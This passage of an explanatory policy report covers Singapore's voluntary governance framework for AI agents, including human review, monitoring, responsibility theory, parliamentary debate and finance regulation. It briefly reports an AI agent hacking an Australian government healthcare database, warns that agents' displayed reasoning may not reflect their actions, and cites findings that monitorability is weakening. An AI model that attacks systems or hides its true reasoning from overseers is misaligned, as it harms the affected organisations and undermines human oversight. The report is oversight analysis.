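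IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise how agents typically fail, for example by relying on outdated policies. Reviewers should know enough about the work to judge it, and should understand that the reasoning a model displays may not faithfully explain what it did. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people and trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents may misjudge, such as unusual career paths. Recruiters also see matching scores and the reasons for each ranking. This information can help them spot a poor recommendation, but it may also encourage them to accept the agents' ranking.

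Automated alerts can supplement human reviewers by flagging attempts to access forbidden data or repeated failed tool calls. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when a supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers a new kind of action. This default is a strong safeguard because it does not rely on anyone's attention, although it may delay urgent work. It does not help when a supervisor is available but approves requests without reading them.

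### Phased rollout and monitoring

Organisations can also reduce alert fatigue by asking for fewer approvals, as GovTech did when it introduced coding agents. It released Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on lower-risk systems. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data.

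GovTech used this phase to prepare central logging, trial a procedure for connecting to approved MCP servers, and test its safeguards with simulated attacks. In the second phase, it is extending access first to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. It is also adding MCP connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma.

GovTech also began letting developers run agents in a sandbox built into the operating system, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking for approval. This is a better response to reviewer fatigue than telling reviewers to concentrate, because the sandbox limits damage even when nobody is watching and leaves reviewers more time for the decisions that need them. IMDA's account gives no figures on incidents or approvals, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

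Monitoring has to continue after rollout because testing cannot cover everything. IMDA recommends prioritising high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes, and deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review. A serious one might pause the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic failure might require shutting the agent down and using a fallback. Organisations should prevent anyone from deleting the records of a failure. They should also review changes to the system, lightly for a small prompt edit and fully for a new model or more autonomy.

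IMDA acknowledges that agents produce huge logs and that it is difficult to find the dangerous events in real time. Monitoring may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in testing at the UK AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make models monitorable were found to be weakening.

### Duties to end users

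The framework's fourth dimension gives end users some responsibility, but the organisation must first equip them for it. The company should tell people at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent. They should also know what it can do and decide, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision. IMDA suggests that the company might ask users to double-check everything the agent tells them, but this is unrealistic for customers who cannot see the company's records. The company should still check the agent itself rather than rely on such a notice.

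Workday's internal finance and human resources agents display a notice that they use AI. Factsheets explain what the agents can do, such as comparing candidates with job requirements, and what they cannot do, such as making hiring decisions or changing worker records. When an agent makes a recommendation in a sensitive area, it lists the data and main factors behind the recommendation, along with any uncertainties.

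Employees who use agents in their work need training as well as information. Some can also help design the agents' procedures. Ant International, a payments company, is trialling a tool that lets employees describe a task in ordinary language and confirm each step before software turns the procedure into code. A compliance officer can then review the whole procedure before it runs, which may be easier than judging actions one at a time.

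Agents may also take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff usually learn. IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving staff enough training and practice to keep those skills, so they can still do critical work by hand when an agent fails.

Losing these skills would weaken oversight too. An analyst who has never written a report without an agent will find it harder to notice what is missing from a draft. The override rate might not reveal the problem, because it is low both when reviewers cannot recognise errors and when the agent makes few mistakes.

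### The Accountability Horizon

IMDA assumes that good design can keep people accountable. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this is impossible for some highly autonomous systems. Their theorem concerns a mathematical model in which people and AI agents produce outcomes together, and each participant receives a share of the responsibility. The shares must meet four conditions:

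- **Attributability:** participants bear responsibility only for outcomes that their actions affected.
- **Foreseeability:** a participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which that participant could have predicted the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share reaches a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The model also makes three technical assumptions. The first is that each AI agent partly follows human intentions and partly acts on its own private information. The second is that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they have some effect on it. The third is that feedback between participants settles into a single stable state.

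The theorem applies only if at least one person and one AI agent are in the same feedback loop. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of its actions that its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest autonomy among the AI agents in such loops is *a*, and the number of participants in the smallest such loop is *n*.

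Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that, for outcomes produced by the loop, no participant's foresight can exceed 1 − *a*. Foreseeability therefore limits total responsibility to *n*(1 − *a*), while completeness requires a total of 1. The two conditions conflict when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold, the "Accountability Horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.667 for a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7 in a loop of three, the participants can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, which leaves 10% unassigned. Audits and explanations cannot close the gap unless they reduce the agents' autonomy.

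Deployments that follow IMDA's advice should rarely cross this threshold. If an agent does not react to a person's review of its output, there is no loop, and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is. This is roughly the case at PwC, where specialists refine the drafts themselves. CodeBuddy forms a loop because it responds to the engineer's decisions, but *a* would exceed 0.5 only if the engineer would not approve more than half of its actions. Least privilege and checkpoints should keep an agent well below that.

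Tibebu and Shemtaga's main examples also fall below the threshold of 0.667. Using illustrative values, they score a hospital system at 0.175 and a group of trading agents at 0.621. The trading agents would cross the threshold with slightly more autonomy. In tests on 3,000 simulated systems, the model behaved as the theorem predicts, but no one has yet measured these values in a real deployment.

The foreseeability condition is also much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose a driver and a dispatcher both know that a trip on an icy road carries a 1% risk of a crash, and the crash happens. The condition would limit their combined responsibility to 2%, leaving 98% with nobody, even though no AI was involved. The law generally takes a broader view. Blycha and colleagues explain that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about, so a deployer cannot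 escape responsibility by pointing out that its agent is unpredictable.

Staying below the threshold does not guarantee human accountability either, because the model can assign responsibility to AI agents. In the hospital example, the loop contains one physician and two AI agents. Foreseeability limits the physician's share to 82.5%, so at least 17.5% would go to the AI agents, which cannot be held accountable. IMDA's position is incompatible with that limit because it makes a hospital that chooses to deploy the system accountable for the whole outcome, including what nobody foresaw.

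## Voluntary status and reception in Singapore and abroad

IMDA's guidance on accountability is not legally binding. The framework sets no penalty for deployers that ignore it and does not require outside audits to check compliance. Following it does not protect a deployer from legal claims.

Other laws still bind anyone who uses an agent. In an October 2025 parliamentary reply, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the laws that cover many AI risks, alongside guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal sector.

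If a company's agent screens job applicants and rejects the older ones, the company faces no consequence merely for omitting the human checkpoint that IMDA recommends, which might have prevented this. The rejections themselves, however, may be unlawful under employment law. This protection comes from the Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI (2026) was still calling "upcoming" in July 2026.

### The government's case

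One of the four premises behind the government's case for voluntary guidance is that most of the risks are already known. In October 2025 MDDI described many of them as "extensions of existing challenges", and IMDA calls them "familiar". But *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) reports that Teo said in July 2026 that the errors and safety issues that arise from agents are "honestly not completely well understood". These statements can both be true, since prompt injection is a known fault even if nobody can predict what a compromised agent with access to twenty systems will do next. Still, if the consequences are poorly understood, the government cannot be confident that rules written for older systems are enough.

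It also argues that existing law covers many of these risks. The law does address many harms after they happen, but it leaves gaps beforehand. When MPs asked MDDI about telling the public when they are dealing with an agent, and about human review of automated decisions, MDDI cited no law that requires either.

A third premise is that safeguards and tests are immature. To enforce a standard, a regulator needs a consistent way to check compliance, and IMDA acknowledges that agents need new testing methods. But companies can already take some measures, such as disclosing that they use an agent, keeping logs and removing permissions the agent does not need.

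The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which IMDA staff helped to steer and write, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This finding concerns AI developers, but the same incentive problem applies to a deployer that saves money by skipping safeguards.

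The strongest argument for keeping the framework voluntary is that IMDA can revise guidance quickly. It published version 1.5 four months after version 1.0, and few legislatures could match that. MDDI said in July 2026 that guidelines also give regulators useful feedback for later policy. However, Parliament could pass a short law imposing a general duty and leave the details to guidance that IMDA keeps revising. The feedback comes from organisations that volunteer it, so regulators learn least about the deployers that ignore the framework.

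### Questions in Parliament

MPs have repeatedly asked when the government would go further. In October 2025, Andre Low asked what specific plan it had to regulate high-risk agents and whether the plan would include new legal powers over what AI does and produces. MDDI conceded that existing frameworks needed adapting to more autonomous systems, but it announced no legislation and did not address the question about powers.

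In May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure meaningful human accountability without explicit disclosure requirements, and what would trigger enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework's advice on disclosure and replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. It promised to keep monitoring how sectors use agents and to adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would trigger enforceable standards.

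MDDI's wording on human review also shows why some of the framework would work badly as law. IMDA counts sending messages as irreversible, so a strict rule would require a person to review every reply from a customer service agent. A duty to disclose the use of an agent would be much easier to write and enforce, so the case for keeping disclosure voluntary is weaker.

In July Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would justify regulation, and whether the government would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as employment decisions. MDDI gave three general factors: how an organisation deploys the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. It promised timely action where those measures prove inadequate and "a suitable response can be designed". As an example, it cited the law against digitally manipulated content about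 election candidates. That law shows the government will legislate against a narrow, well-defined harm. But MDDI set no threshold for agents and did not commit to mandating human oversight.

Cai Yinzhou raised the issue again in August, asking what standard of care applies to deployers whose agents act without human review of each decision, and whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements. MDDI (2026) summarised the framework and referred him to its answer to Yeo, but did not define a standard of care. A court might still consult the framework when deciding what a careful deployer would have done, which could give the voluntary guidance some legal weight without new legislation.

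### The Australian breach

The questions became more urgent after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (2026) calls it the first known case of AI hacking a government network. On 6 October 2026, Teo told Parliament that no Singapore agency had received a report of an unsupervised AI agent attacking its systems. Her answer does not cover attacks that went unnoticed or mistakes by agents that private companies deploy.

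The next day Tan Kiat How said that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems" to account for agents' greater autonomy. MDDI had given Low the same sentence a year earlier, apart from the word "also". In between, the government had published the agentic framework, version 1.5 and CSA's guidance on securing agents. But these are all guidance, and Tan did not say when the review would end.

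A compulsory framework would have done little to stop a breach like Australia's, because the victim had not deployed the agent. A country needs ordinary cybersecurity to protect itself from other people's agents. Tan mentioned existing incident reporting rules and regulators' work with operators of critical infrastructure, where some safeguards are mandatory. In an earlier reply on AI-enabled attacks, MDDI urged organisations to patch faster and monitor continuously, because attackers now exploit newly disclosed weaknesses much sooner.

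### Firmer expectations in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than IMDA. It issued AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026, the day of Tan's statement. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

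MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability. According to Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), institutions have until October 2027 to meet the first group of expectations, which cover oversight and risk management systems. They have another year to meet the rest, which cover the institution's capabilities and controls over an AI system's life cycle. Institutions also answer for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). IMDA likewise considers deployers accountable for the agents they buy.

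These are supervisory expectations rather than legislation, but they carry more weight than IMDA's advice because MAS supervises the firms they apply to. MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

Meanwhile, MAS and industry have developed a more specific proposal called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) explains that it adds system-level checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before they happen, to keep them within a set mandate and risk limits. Firms have tested it in areas such as payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

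Senior figures in finance want tighter limits on AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In November, Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager, as Tan Nai Lun reported in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026).

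Two days later MAS's current head, Chia Der Jiun, told consumers not to give agents their financial login details because safeguards are still too weak. Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority. This would address a problem that IMDA's advice to deployers largely doesn't cover. A bank can limit its own agents, but it may not be able to tell a customer's agent from the customer when the agent logs in with the customer's password.

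### Accredited testers and agent identity

Singapore has also made it easier for deployers to find outside testers. On 14 October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation launched a programme to accredit firms that test AI for one year, based on their technical, operational and financial standing. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne reports that the programme recognises specific competencies, so an accredited firm may not be qualified to test every kind of system.

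The programme accredits testers, not agents, and deployers do not have to hire an accredited tester. The group of experts is also small. IMDA lists AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro among the framework's contributors, and Knovel and PwC also feature in its case studies.

Similarly, in the November 2026 debate on Tin Pei Ling's proposed registry, Lau supported the aim of letting agents work securely across platforms without "walled gardens", but preferred to build on industry standards first. One possible basis is the Domain Name System, which matches website names to network addresses. AsiaOne reports that IMDA is studying with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the system could also identify agents. A bank could use a verified name to check whose agent it was dealing with, but would still need to know what the customer had authorised the agent to do.

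### Evidence that the framework works

The framework's evidence comes mostly from its case studies. IMDA invites organisations to submit their own experience as examples of responsible deployment, which encourages them to send successes and gives them little reason to report serious harm caused by their agents.

The clearest before-and-after figures in the case studies concern time and money. Dayos reports its savings on software licences, and Cyber Sierra reports that its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither figure measures whether the agents became safer. IMDA gives no incident rates for organisations before and after they adopted its recommendations, or for similar organisations that did not adopt them.

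Some of the practices also predate the framework. GovTech's rollout of coding agents and the trial with Google both began in 2025. These examples show that the advice is feasible, since organisations were already following parts of it, but not that the framework changed anyone's behaviour.

The contributors were mostly companies and government agencies. IMDA thanks eight agencies and about 60 organisations listed as industry, a few of which are professional or research bodies. The agencies include the Competition and Consumer Commission, but the list has no trade unions or universities. The contributors know how companies run agents but are less likely to know what happens to a rejected job applicant or a customer who cannot reach a person.

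To measure the framework's effect, researchers would need to know which organisations follow it and how often their agents cause harm. Because the framework is voluntary, deployers do not have to report whether they follow it. MAS could collect this information from the institutions it supervises, so finance is a good place to start measuring.

### Reception abroad

The framework's best chance of adoption abroad is in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Singapore will chair in 2027. Lau said that Singapore intends to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents in the region. She did not announce that ASEAN would adopt the framework itself, but ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance, which covers the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework, is a precedent.

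Citations of the framework are easier to find than evidence that organisations follow it. Bengio and colleagues describe how Singapore, the US, China and the EU approach each of ten principles for managing agents. Law firms have recommended the framework to clients, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a useful best-practice guide for any organisation considering agents.

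Other governments are working on the same problems. China issued a guide on agents in 2026, and the US standards agency, NIST, has an initiative on agent standards. In July 2026 the French data protection authority published a note with the country's AI and Digital Council on how agents may strain the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes the note as exploratory and mentions similar work by the British and Spanish regulators. Like IMDA's framework, the French note is not binding, but it interprets a law that regulators can enforce.

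The EU AI Act, which is binding and carries fines, differs most from Singapore's approach. Its duties, which take effect in stages, include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and designing high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, so that people can oversee them. Lim and Yeo had asked MDDI about much the same protections. However, the Act was not written specifically for agents, and IMDA gives much more detailed advice on, for example, agents' permissions and identities.

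### Scholarly reception

In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir describe Singapore's framework as apparently the only formal one that explicitly addresses agentic AI. They credit it with filling a gap, but their review doesn't show whether it works, because the 21 peer-reviewed papers they covered were published between 2020 and 2025, before the framework.

Critics also fault the framework for lacking a generally accepted definition of an agent. IMDA acknowledges this gap. The gap matters little while the framework is voluntary, because a company unsure whether its software counts as an agent can follow the advice that applies to it. It would matter much more in a law, where the definition would determine who could face a penalty.

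Readers can also mistake the framework's advice for rules. For example, it lists giving agents their own identities among the practices that organisations "should consider", but does not require it. Criticism of the 2020 framework may also not apply to the 2026 one. An objection that the earlier text neglects autonomous action, for instance, would be unfair to the later one.
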